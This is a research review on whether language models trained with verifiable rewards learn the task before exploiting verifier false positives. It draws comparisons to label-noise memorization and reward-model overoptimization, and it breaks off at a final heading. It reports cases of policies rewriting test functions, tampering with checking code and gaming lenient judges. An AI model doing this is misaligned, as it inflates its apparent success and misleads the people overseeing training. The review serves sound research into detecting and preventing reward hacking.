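# Whether policies learn the task before they exploit a verifier's false positives

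## Imperfect verifiers and the question of what is learned first

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models with rewards from an automatic check. The model samples responses to a prompt, a program or a second model scores each one, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Most open models built for reasoning are trained this way. The method depends on the quality of the check, which can be wrong. A test suite can pass a program that fails on untested inputs, and a language model acting as judge can approve a response that contains no answer.

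A model in training can raise its score by getting better at the task or by producing more of the wrong responses that the verifier accepts. Both can happen in one run, and the order matters because a developer who knew that the model would learn the task first could stop training before it started exploiting the verifier's errors. Classifiers trained on partly wrong labels tend to fit the correct labels first, which gives some reason to expect the same order here. But a classifier trains on a fixed set of examples, whereas a language model under reinforcement learning generates its own, so the analogy may not hold.

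### Policies, verifiers and their errors

The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The verifier scores those responses. It can be an answer checker that compares a final answer with a key, a test suite that runs submitted code, a language-model judge, or a reward model trained to predict which responses people prefer. Verifier reward, which many papers call the proxy reward, is the score that training optimizes. True reward is performance on the intended task, measured by a trusted grader not used in training.

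That grader is more reliable in some studies than in others. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers, where arithmetic determines every correct answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) worked with medical and science questions, which have no such answer key. They used a panel of three strong language models from different developers, which they treat as a better reference than the training judge but not as ground truth. If an order of learning appears only when measured against such a panel, it could partly reflect the panel's own mistakes.

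A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that checkers which match answers against a key mostly produce false negatives, while language-model judges mostly produce false positives. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language-model verifier produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. False negatives can slow learning or lower the policy's final performance by withholding reward from correct responses, but only false positives reward the policy for wrong responses.

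The pattern of false positives matters more than their rate. Egashira and colleagues call a verifier's error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some other feature of the prompt or response. Their examples of systematic errors include a verifier that accepts any output containing a chosen keyword and one that accepts a wrong number if it is close enough to the right one. Random error rates stay constant throughout training, but systematic error rates can rise because the policy can learn to produce the feature that triggers the error. Whether the policy learns the task or the exploit first is therefore a question only for systematic errors, since purely random errors give it no feature to learn.

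A policy may be unable to exploit even a systematic false positive. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable only when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitation, or reward hacking, means producing false positives more often because they earn reward. If a policy produces many false positives from the start and the rate stays the same, the verifier is bad but the policy has not yet exploited it.

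### One update, worked through

Many of the experiments on this question use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced, or a close variant of it. For each prompt the policy samples a group of responses and the verifier scores each of them. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

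A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in a response receives the same advantage.

If a group of eight responses to one prompt contains two correct answers, one false positive and five responses that the verifier rejects, then three responses have reward 1 and five have reward 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each accepted response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each rejected response gets about −0.77. The false positive gets the same advantage as the two correct answers, so the update does not distinguish skill from exploitation. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) divides by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation, as some software does. This gives +1.21 and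 −0.72 for the same group, and all three accepted responses still get equal advantages.

A perfect verifier would have accepted only the two correct responses, giving each an advantage of +1.73 and every other response −0.58. The mistake therefore reinforces the wrong response instead of discouraging it, and reduces the advantage of each correct response by about a quarter. The advantage of a passing response shrinks as more responses pass, from +2.65 if only one of the eight passes to +0.38 if seven do. If all eight pass, their rewards are identical and the group contributes nothing to the update, so a policy whose responses all pass stops learning from the verifier, however many of them are wrong.

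Training as a whole also fails to distinguish correct responses from false positives. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, write p for the probability that the verifier accepts a response and q for the fraction of accepted responses that are false positives. With no false negatives, correct responses have probability p(1 − q) and false positives have probability pq. The training objective is p alone. In their language-model experiment, verifier reward rose while correctness fell. When p rises and p(1 − q) falls, q must have risen.

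### Hack share and onset

The hack share, q, is the fraction of accepted responses that are false positives. Several studies instead report the fraction of all responses that are false positives. If a verifier accepts 20% of a policy's responses, all of them wrongly, the hack share is 100%, but only 20% of all responses are false positives.

Pooling accepted responses across prompts can make the hack share rise during training even when it stays constant on each prompt. Suppose the share is 10% on an easy prompt and 50% on a hard one, and that the verifier at first accepts half of the responses to the easy prompt and a tenth of those to the hard one. The pooled hack share is then about 17%. If training raises acceptance to 90% on both prompts without changing the share on either, the pooled figure rises to 30%, because the hard prompt now accounts for a larger fraction of accepted responses.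 Someone looking for late exploitation could easily mistake this drift for it. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found a drift of this kind of almost 6 percentage points in their setting, so they compute the share for each prompt and then average.

Onset is the training step at which exploitation passes a stated threshold, and thresholds vary widely. Lyu and colleagues require false positives of one kind to rise at least 5 percentage points above their level at step 0 in two consecutive evaluations, so that a judge's initial errors do not count. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) places the onset of sustained hacking at the point where a quarter of responses are hacks. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses half of all sampled responses. If false positives rose steadily from zero to 60% over 600 steps, these thresholds would put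 the onset near steps 50, 250 and 500, so a claim that exploitation "came late" means little unless the threshold is stated.

A single run also provides little evidence about timing. Deng and colleagues trained repeatedly with identical settings and got different onsets, so they predict a distribution of onset steps instead of one number. Even within a run, the measured onset can depend on the chosen thresholds. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known bias in a judge and applied twelve pairs of thresholds to each run. For a bias towards a certain output format, the resulting onsets ranged from step 301 to step 443.

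### Three claims under one name

"Skill first" can stand for at least three different claims, and evidence for one of them often leaves the others open.

The rise-and-fall claim is that true reward goes up before it comes down. Testing it requires a trusted grader, a fixed set of prompts held out from training, and scores from several checkpoints (saved copies of the model), since comparing only the first and last can miss a peak in between. The term overoptimization comes from this pattern and refers to further training that raises verifier reward while true reward falls. The best-known curves of this shape come from learned reward models. The claim is weak because true reward can rise even while the policy is mostly learning to exploit the verifier. Suppose acceptance goes from 30% to 60% while the hack share goes from 10% to 40%. Correct responses rise from 27% to 36%, so true reward improves,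 but false positives rise from 3% to 24%. Most of the added verifier reward came from exploitation, yet if true reward later fell, the run would still fit the rise-and-fall pattern.

The low-share claim is that the hack share stays low until true reward has made most of its gain, which rules that case out. When the verifier also makes false negatives, a curve of true reward is not enough to test the claim, because accepted responses must then be sorted into right and wrong at each checkpoint. This requires a trusted grader to audit a sample of accepted responses. Small audits leave the hack share uncertain early in a run, which is the period in question. For example, 10 false positives in a sample of 200 are compatible with a true hack share of roughly 3% to 9%. Testing the claim also requires numerical thresholds for "low" and "most", and the total gain is known only after true reward has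 peaked.

The saturation claim, that exploitation starts only after skill has stopped improving, is stronger still. True reward can mislead here because it may level off when the policy has learned all it can, when the policy now uses its attempts on the exploit, or when nearly every response passes and the updates have become negligible. Telling these apart requires measuring skill without the exploit. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) does this by testing the trained model with the loophole disabled. Even this test may understate skill, since a model that keeps trying the disabled exploit fails on problems it could have solved. A second run from the same starting model, trained with an accurate verifier, helps show whether there was anything left to learn.

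Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, show how hard this is to settle from reward curves. Their models could either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the code that checked the solution. When cheating emerged, true reward levelled off in some models and fell in others. The falling curves count against the idea that exploitation merely takes over once learning ends, because those models were losing correct solutions they had already been producing. The flat curves fit the saturation claim, but they are equally consistent with the exploit having cut learning short.

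### The rival orders

Exploitation could also come first. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two models that tried to rewrite the test function in a large fraction of their responses from the first step of training on programming problems. The attempts failed, the models went back to solving the problems between roughly steps 10 and 25, and successful rewriting took over after that. This is a case of exploitation coming first only if failed attempts count, and the hack share excludes them because they earn no reward.

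Skill and exploitation can also grow together. Mahmoud and colleagues compared successive checkpoints of a policy trained against a weak judge on medical questions, and measured what share of the newly credited grading criteria their reference panel unanimously rejected. That share rose from 39% in the first interval to 65% by the end. The policy's score from the panel also improved over part of the run, so real and false gains were mixed from the start.

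Exploitation may also never grow. Six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly by reinforcement learning did not learn to cheat, and two of the eight settings that Wang and colleagues built to invite exploitation produced none. In a theoretical analysis, Li and colleagues consider the ideal end point of training with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from its starting point. At this end point, training has multiplied the probability of every accepted response to a prompt by the same factor, so correct responses and false positives have grown in proportion and the prompt's hack share is the same as in the starting model. Practical training departs from this ideal, and studies disagree on whether it mostly inherits false positives from the starting model or amplifies them.

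Verifier reward can rise under any of these orders. The invented figures below, given as percentages of all responses, describe four runs that have the same verifier reward at each point.

| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward in every run | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Skill first | 27 correct, 3 false positive | 55 correct, 5 false positive | 30 correct, 60 false positive |
| Exploitation first | 27 correct, 3 false positive | 20 correct, 40 false positive | 60 correct, 30 false positive |
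| Both together | 27 correct, 3 false positive | 42 correct, 18 false positive | 54 correct, 36 false positive |
| Exploitation never grows | 27 correct, 3 false positive | 57 correct, 3 false positive | 87 correct, 3 false positive |

In real training runs, the verifier's score can also diverge from correctness without being noticed. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to cite the reasons behind access-control decisions, using a verifier that did not penalize irrelevant extra reasons. The verifier's score ended at 0.940, while an exact grader's score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Better logging would not have exposed the gap. Moya and colleagues prove that the full record of prompts, responses and verifier scores has the same distribution whether or not some of the accepted responses are wrong, so a monitor with no other information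 about correctness cannot tell the two cases apart. Someone who spots the errors by reading the responses is using outside knowledge, so this counts as an audit.

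## Image classifiers trained on wrong labels

The expectation that policies learn the task first comes from image classification, where researchers can corrupt a known fraction of the training labels and see which labels a network fits. Earlier experiments had shown that deep networks can fit entirely random labels. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) studied when in training this happens. They gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before accuracy on the training labels became high, then fell as the network fitted the random labels.

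Held-out accuracy corresponds to true reward here, and accuracy on the corrupted training labels corresponds to verifier reward, so these curves fit the rise-and-fall claim. Stopping at the peak does not avoid all the damage from random labels, since the peak was lower when more of the labels were random. Arpit and colleagues also counted the held-out images whose predicted class changed after pixel changes too small for a person to notice. The count rose sharply once the network began fitting the random labels, which suggests that it was fitting its decision boundaries to individual images.

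Liu, Razavian and colleagues (*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, 2020) trained a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random, and tracked its predictions on the mislabelled images separately. Early in training, the network assigned many of these images to their true class, but it later switched to the wrong labels. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, 2019) found the same pattern on MNIST with half of the labels corrupted. After a few passes through the data, their network's predictions on the training images matched the true labels almost 100% of the time. After 200 passes, it had fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly.

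Classifiers fit most correct labels before most wrong ones, but the ordering is incomplete. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023), in *Late Stopping*, ranked 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, 18,000 of which had random label errors, by how soon the network settled on the label it had received for each. Of the first 25,000 images, 93.6% had correct labels, and of the last 15,000, 96.4% had wrong ones. This supports the low-share claim, which for a classifier means that few of the labels fitted so far are wrong. The saturation claim fails even here, because the network had fitted about 1,600 wrong labels while some 3,600 correct ones remained unfitted.

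### Why random errors come late

Liu and colleagues explain the order through the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. Each image contributes its own features to the gradient, multiplied by a coefficient for each class:

coefficient = c − y

Here c is the probability the network assigns to the class, and y is 1 if the label names that class and 0 otherwise. The further the network's prediction is from the label, the more the image changes the weights.

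With two classes, c starts at about 0.5 for every image, so all coefficients start at the same size. Images of one class share features. If 80% of the labels are correct, correctly labelled images push the weights for those features one way and mislabelled images push them the other way, for a net push of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 in the right direction. With more classes, random errors interfere even less because they are spread across the other classes. If 40% of cat photographs have a label drawn at random from nine other classes, 60% of the photographs push towards "cat" and only about 4% towards any one alternative.

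The network applies the same weights to every image, so it also learns to classify the mislabelled images correctly. As it becomes more confident in the true class, the coefficient of a correctly labelled image shrinks and that of a mislabelled image grows. In the two-class example, if the predictions for all images changed together, the pushes along the common features would balance when the network gave the true class a probability of 0.8, since 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8. Each mislabelled image would then have a coefficient of 0.8, four times that of a correctly labelled one. The network can reduce that coefficient only by using details peculiar to the image. Learning those details has little effect on its predictions for other images, so it has to memorize the wrong labels more or less one at a time.

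Liu and colleagues prove that even a linear classifier can learn the correct labels before it memorises the wrong ones. Their data come from two Gaussian clusters centred on opposite points, v and −v, with a small spread in every direction. A coin flip replaces each label with probability Δ, so about Δ/2 of the labels are wrong. The numbers of examples and dimensions both grow without limit, while the ratio of dimensions to examples stays between 1 − Δ/2 and 1. Under these assumptions, gradient descent first moves the classifier towards the correct boundary, and its accuracy on the mislabelled examples, judged by their true labels, rises from about 50% to more than 99.99%. If training then continues indefinitely, the classifier fits every wrong label, which it can do because the data have enough dimensions unrelated to v to distinguish individual examples.

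Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak prove a guarantee for early stopping. It covers a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss on inputs that fall into tight, distinct clusters. All members of a cluster have the same true label, and at most a fraction δ/8 of the labels in each cluster are wrong, where δ is the smallest gap between two class labels on a scale from −1 to 1. After a number of steps that depends on how distinct the clusters are, the network predicts the true label of every training input, including the mislabeled ones. Fitting the wrong labels takes longer because the network must give very different outputs to nearly identical inputs. For two inputs a distance ε apart, the weights must move at least on the order of δ/ε from their starting values.

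The proof allows few wrong labels. With two classes labelled −1 and 1, δ = 2 and up to 25% of the labels in each cluster can be wrong. With ten evenly spaced classes, δ = 2/9 and the limit is below 3%, far less than the 50% that the network tolerated on MNIST. The proof also keeps the weights close to their starting values, but they often move further in practical training. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) removes that restriction for a two-layer convolutional network. Each input in its model has one patch that carries the class and another of pure noise. The network first classifies every training input by its true class, then uses the noise patches to fit some of the wrong labels. All of these proofs assume that wrong labels are a minority among similar inputs.

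Networks can also fit wrong labels first when the errors are purely random. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, with a fraction of the answers replaced by random wrong ones. The networks fitted the wrong answers slightly before the correct ones, and a three-layer network did the same on MNIST. Liu and Lu link this reversal to full-batch training, in which each update uses the whole training set and mislabelled examples can have larger gradients from the start. Most practical training uses small batches, so the result limits the generality of the rule that networks fit correct labels first more than it limits the rule's practical relevance. Poor performance late in training can also hide a skill that the network still has. When 80% of the training answers in the addition task were wrong, keeping only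 the dominant frequency in each neuron's weights restored almost perfect accuracy on new sums.

### What early stopping gained

Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?*, based a training method called Prestopping on networks' tendency to fit correct labels before wrong ones. They define the best stopping point as the point where two fractions are equal: the fraction of fitted labels that are correct, which falls during training, and the fraction of correct labels that the network has fitted, which rises. The fraction of fitted labels that are wrong corresponds to the hack share.

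Finding that point exactly requires every true label, so Song and colleagues tested two ways to estimate it. One stops training when error is lowest on a small validation set with clean labels. The other needs only the noise rate and stops when training error has fallen to that rate, for example to 40% if 40% of the labels are wrong. The second rule is inexact because the network fits some wrong labels before it has fitted every correct one, and it performed worse than clean validation.

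After the early stop, Prestopping resumes training on only the examples whose labels the network has fitted, and it updates that set as training goes on. On CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100, with random errors in 40% of the labels, its test error was 0.3 to 11.7 percentage points lower than competing methods for noisy labels. On two datasets with naturally occurring errors, it was 0.4 to 8.2 points lower. These figures measure the whole procedure, including the second round of training, so stopping alone achieved less.

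Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* that wrong labels harm a network's later layers sooner than its earlier ones, so a single stopping point may not suit the whole network. On CIFAR-10, their progressive early stopping trains the whole network for 25 passes, freezes the early layers, then retrains the last block from scratch for 7 passes and the final layer for 5. They fixed these numbers in advance and used them for every type of error. The table gives their results in per cent. In pair noise, all mislabelled images of a class get the same wrong label, that of a neighbouring class.

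| Wrong labels | Test accuracy, ordinary early stopping | Test accuracy, progressive early stopping | Correct labels among those fitted, ordinary early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random | 82.6 | 85.9 | 98.8 |
| 50% random | 70.8 | 75.9 | 94.7 |
| 45% pair noise | 60.6 | 62.4 | 72.5 |
| 20% dependent on the image | 84.4 | 86.6 | 98.7 |
| 40% dependent on the image | 74.7 | 77.1 | 90.8 |

Stopping early can keep a network from fitting some useful correct labels that it would learn late. Yuan and colleagues point out that these often belong to unusual members of a class, which a network needs to see to handle rare cases. Test error can also fall, rise and then fall again as training continues, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. *Instance-dependent Early Stopping* (2025) describes training on CIFAR-100 with 10% wrong labels, a setting that can produce this pattern. Longer training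 there generalized better than conventional early stopping.

### Errors that follow a pattern

The last column of the table shows how much the order of learning depends on the errors being random. With 50% random errors, 94.7% of the labels that the early-stopped network had fitted were correct. With 45% pair noise, only 72.5% were. Random errors spread half of a class's photographs over nine wrong labels. Pair noise gives 45% of them the same wrong label and leaves 55% with the correct one, so the features they share push the network only weakly towards the true class. Song and colleagues likewise found that networks memorize pair noise sooner than random noise.

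Human labelling errors also follow patterns. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, had three paid workers label each CIFAR-10 training image. Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time. Majority voting reduced the error rate to 9%, and choosing a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one raised it to 40%. Workers often confused trucks with cars, and their errors depended on the image's appearance as well as its class.

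Wei and colleagues isolated the effect of that dependence by making synthetic errors that confused each pair of classes at the same rate as the human errors but did not depend on the individual image. Ordinary training on the human errors gave test accuracy 4 to 9 percentage points lower than training on the synthetic ones, with the largest gap at the 40% error rate. The networks also memorized the human errors more readily. On CIFAR-100 the accuracy gap was only 1.2 points, and some of the "errors" there were defensible, such as the label "man" for a photograph of a man holding a flatfish.

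More recent results also depend on the source of the errors. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) studies wrong labels that arise because the images are degraded. At low and medium error rates, methods for noisy labels behaved much as they do on an established benchmark. At high rates, Co-Teaching performed poorly, while ordinary training remained fairly stable. Co-Teaching uses two networks, each of which picks low-loss examples for the other to train on, so it relies on correct labels being easier to fit. Wrong labels that were nearly as easy to fit as the correct ones would explain its poor performance, but accuracy figures alone cannot establish that this happened.

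In some datasets a network learns the unwanted pattern first. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured the MNIST digits so that the colour matched the digit's class in 99% of the training images. All the labels were correct, but a network could predict nearly all of them from colour alone. A network trained on these images reached 50.3% accuracy on test images where colour was unrelated to the digit, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on data without the correlation. During training, loss on the matching images quickly fell to almost zero. Loss on the remaining 1% rose at first and began to fall only after the network had learned the matching images.

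Nam and colleagues then reversed the task, training the network to predict the colour, with the digit as the misleading feature. The correlation was equally strong, but accuracy was 99.97%, against 100% without the correlation. A misleading feature did harm only when it was easier to learn than the intended one. In the original task, accuracy also fell when there were fewer conflicting examples, from 77.6% when colour matched the digit in 95% of the training images to 35.3% when it matched in 99.5%.

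Nam and colleagues note that these findings fit the random-label experiments if networks first learn whatever is easy and common to many examples. On this account, networks learn the true class first when the errors are random, but there is no reason to expect that order when the errors share a simple feature.

### How rewards differ from labels

A classifier receives a label for every image, however unlikely the network considers that label. The push towards the labelled class is 1 − c, so a surprising label pushes hardest. Reinforcement learning reverses this. For a policy that samples whole responses, the average push on one response, before any rescaling by the training method, is:

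push = π × (r − mean reward)

Here π is the probability that the policy produces the response and r is the response's reward. A wrong response with a probability of 0.001 would produce a push of 0.999 if it were a training label. As a false positive with reward 1, on a prompt where the mean reward is 0.2, it produces an average push of 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008. With groups of eight samples, it would appear in only about one group in 125, and the other groups cannot reinforce it. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the push, but the push still depends on the response being sampled.

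A policy may start exploiting a false positive late in training because it rarely produces the response that the verifier wrongly accepts, even if that response is easy to learn. Once the policy does produce it, reinforcement makes it more frequent, which brings more reinforcement. Correct responses are also reinforced only if the policy samples them, whereas a correct label gives a classifier the right answer to a hard example from the first pass. Whether the policy learns the task before it exploits the verifier therefore depends partly on how often the starting model produces each kind of response.

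The assumption that errors are a minority may also fail. The closest counterpart of a classifier's noise rate is the hack share, which can change as the policy changes and can start above 50% on prompts that the policy almost never solves. When it does, training pushes the policy towards false positives more strongly than towards correct responses from the start, and the proofs about classifiers do not apply.

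Late memorization, if it occurs in policies at all, also has a different cause. A classifier that has learned the true classes still has a large loss on every mislabelled image, which pushes it to fit the wrong labels. When a policy's responses to a prompt are all correct and all pass, the group contributes nothing to the update, so there is no similar push. If all the responses are wrong and only one passes, that false positive gets the largest advantage a group can give. The pressure to exploit should therefore be concentrated on prompts the policy cannot yet solve.

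A wrong label affects one image, but a verifier that accepts a certain wrong response will normally accept it every time the policy produces it. Some systematic errors also recur across prompts.

These differences suggest that whether and when a policy learns a false positive depends on how many prompts share it. Suppose a training set has 1,000 prompts and the policy samples eight responses to each. An isolated false positive, such as a wrong entry in an answer key, earns reward on only one prompt. If the policy gives that wrong answer 1% of the time, it appears on average about once every twelve passes through the data. Reinforcing it teaches the policy little that earns reward on other prompts. Isolated false positives should therefore behave like random wrong labels, which the policy learns late and separately, or never.

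If the verifier accepts a keyword on every prompt and the keyword appears in 1% of responses, it would occur about 80 times per pass. All of those updates would reinforce the same feature, as the matching images did in the coloured-digit experiment. Training would also include fewer counterexamples than Nam's networks had, because the keyword always earns reward. False positives shared across many prompts should therefore become more common early in training, as easy spurious features do, and sometimes before the policy learns the task, if the starting model already produces the trigger and the trigger is easier to learn than the task. Small-model experiments can test this by holding the overall false-positive rate fixed and varying how many prompts share a trigger.

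## Learned reward models: true reward that rises and then falls

A learned reward model is a verifier with systematic errors that nobody introduced deliberately. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labelled with the response people preferred, and it learns to give the preferred response a higher score. If longer answers tended to be better in those pairs, the model may favour length on every prompt, even where extra length adds nothing. Because such an error affects so many prompts, a policy should be able to find it early in training. Yet the best-known curves in which true reward rises and then falls also come from training against reward models, and they look like evidence that the policy learns the task first.

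A reward model gives a score instead of a pass or fail, so a false positive here is a poor response that outscores better ones. Most studies of reward models report average scores and do not count such responses.

### A large model in place of people

Human judgements at every stage of training are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses and marked the one with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy, usually one of 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and tracked its gold score. The study treats the gold score as the true reward, so its results don't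 capture any difference between the gold model and what people want.

They optimized against the proxy using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. They measured each method's KL divergence from the starting policy in nats. For best-of-n, this is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of only about 5.9 nats. In reinforcement learning, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root is a rough measure of training time.

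With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. The same pattern appears with other verifiers. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), true reward peaked around step 240 while the score based on a list of written criteria kept rising.

### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence and set the gold score R to zero at the start. Two formulas fit their measurements:

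best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The coefficients a and b take different values for the two methods. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error. They settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is

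slope = a − b − b log d

Setting this to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d* = exp(a/b − 1)

and the gold score there is b × d*. The gain is gone when log d = a/b. Whatever the coefficients, that happens at e ≈ 2.72 times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

With the illustrative values a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.48 when d = 7.4, a KL divergence of about 55. The gain has disappeared by d = 20.1, a KL divergence of about 403. Most of the improvement comes well before the peak. By d = 3, the score is already 1.14, or 77% of the maximum.

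The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues warn that it probably fails near the starting point. Versions with a finite slope there either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient. Since the formula rises at first for any positive b, a good fit doesn't show that training begins with an improvement. Only the measured scores can show that, and they are least informative about the first few steps.

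### What moves the peak

With larger proxies, true reward peaked later and higher. In the reinforcement-learning fits, a hardly depended on the proxy's size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Because d* depends exponentially on a/b, a small decrease in b can move the peak much further out. Lowering b from 0.2 to 0.15 in the example above moves the peak from d = 7.4 to d = 20.1 and doubles its height to 3.0. With b = 0.2, the whole gain has been lost by d = 20.1.

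Training the proxy on more data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, though a and b followed no clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but training on four times as many distinct comparisons did.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) looked for the missing trend with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only a quarter.

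Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward, for a simplified model in which rewards follow a normal distribution:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the chance that a response is relevant to the prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise the limit. They conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Their experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, so the results do not show whether trained policies follow the same law.

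Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is only weak evidence that more capable policies don't find the proxy's errors sooner, because the comparison covered just two sizes.

### Staying close to the starting policy

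Developers often subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the reward, to keep the policy near its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty helped no more than stopping training early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and a stronger penalty just stopped that movement sooner. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

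In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with openly available models and made 25% of the proxy's training labels wrong. With a single proxy, they needed a weight of 0.2 on the penalty that holds back the policy to eliminate overoptimization, and the final gold score suffered significantly. They then trained five proxies and rewarded each response with the lowest of the five scores, or with the average minus an amount that grew with the disagreement among them. With either method, a weight of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss in gold score.

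In *Pessimism's Paradox*, an ICML workshop paper, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that keeping a policy close to its starting point in an earlier stage of training made later exploitation worse. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of preference pairs at three levels of conservatism, meaning how strongly training held the model to its original behaviour. They then trained each version online against three small reward models and measured true reward as accuracy on school mathematics problems. Their measure of cumulative damage rose with conservatism, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8, and the most conservative version crossed their threshold for exploitation first.

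The evidence for this is thin. It comes from three settings of one model, and the gap between proxy and true reward was negative for most of the training. In the least conservative run, the gap fell to −3 million, which suggests that the normalization was unstable. The online penalty also grew with the conservatism setting, so the three runs differed in more than their starting points. Sahoo and colleagues blame a loss of variety in the more conservative models' outputs, but their measure of variety was nearly the same in all three models.

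### Retraining the reward model

The peak also moves if developers update the proxy during training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, they sampled new pairs of responses from the latest policy, labelled them with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and trained a new proxy. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, though some overoptimization remained. Most of the improvement had come by the third round. The best version trained each proxy on the data from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from its original state every time.

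Gao and colleagues predicted that covering a distance d in k rounds, with a fresh proxy for each, would add b × d × log k to the gold score. With the coefficients used above, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 20.1 from zero to 5.6. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. Wolf and colleagues' restarts break the second assumption, so their diminishing gains do not test the formula directly.

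The improvement does show that the timing of the fall depends on how well the proxy covers the policy's current outputs. The same starting policy can overoptimize early against one proxy and hardly at all against another, which suggests that the peak does not mark a fixed stage in the policy's learning. Stopping too late can still do lasting harm. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, a policy that had overoptimized did not recover, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds.

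### What a rise and fall shows about order

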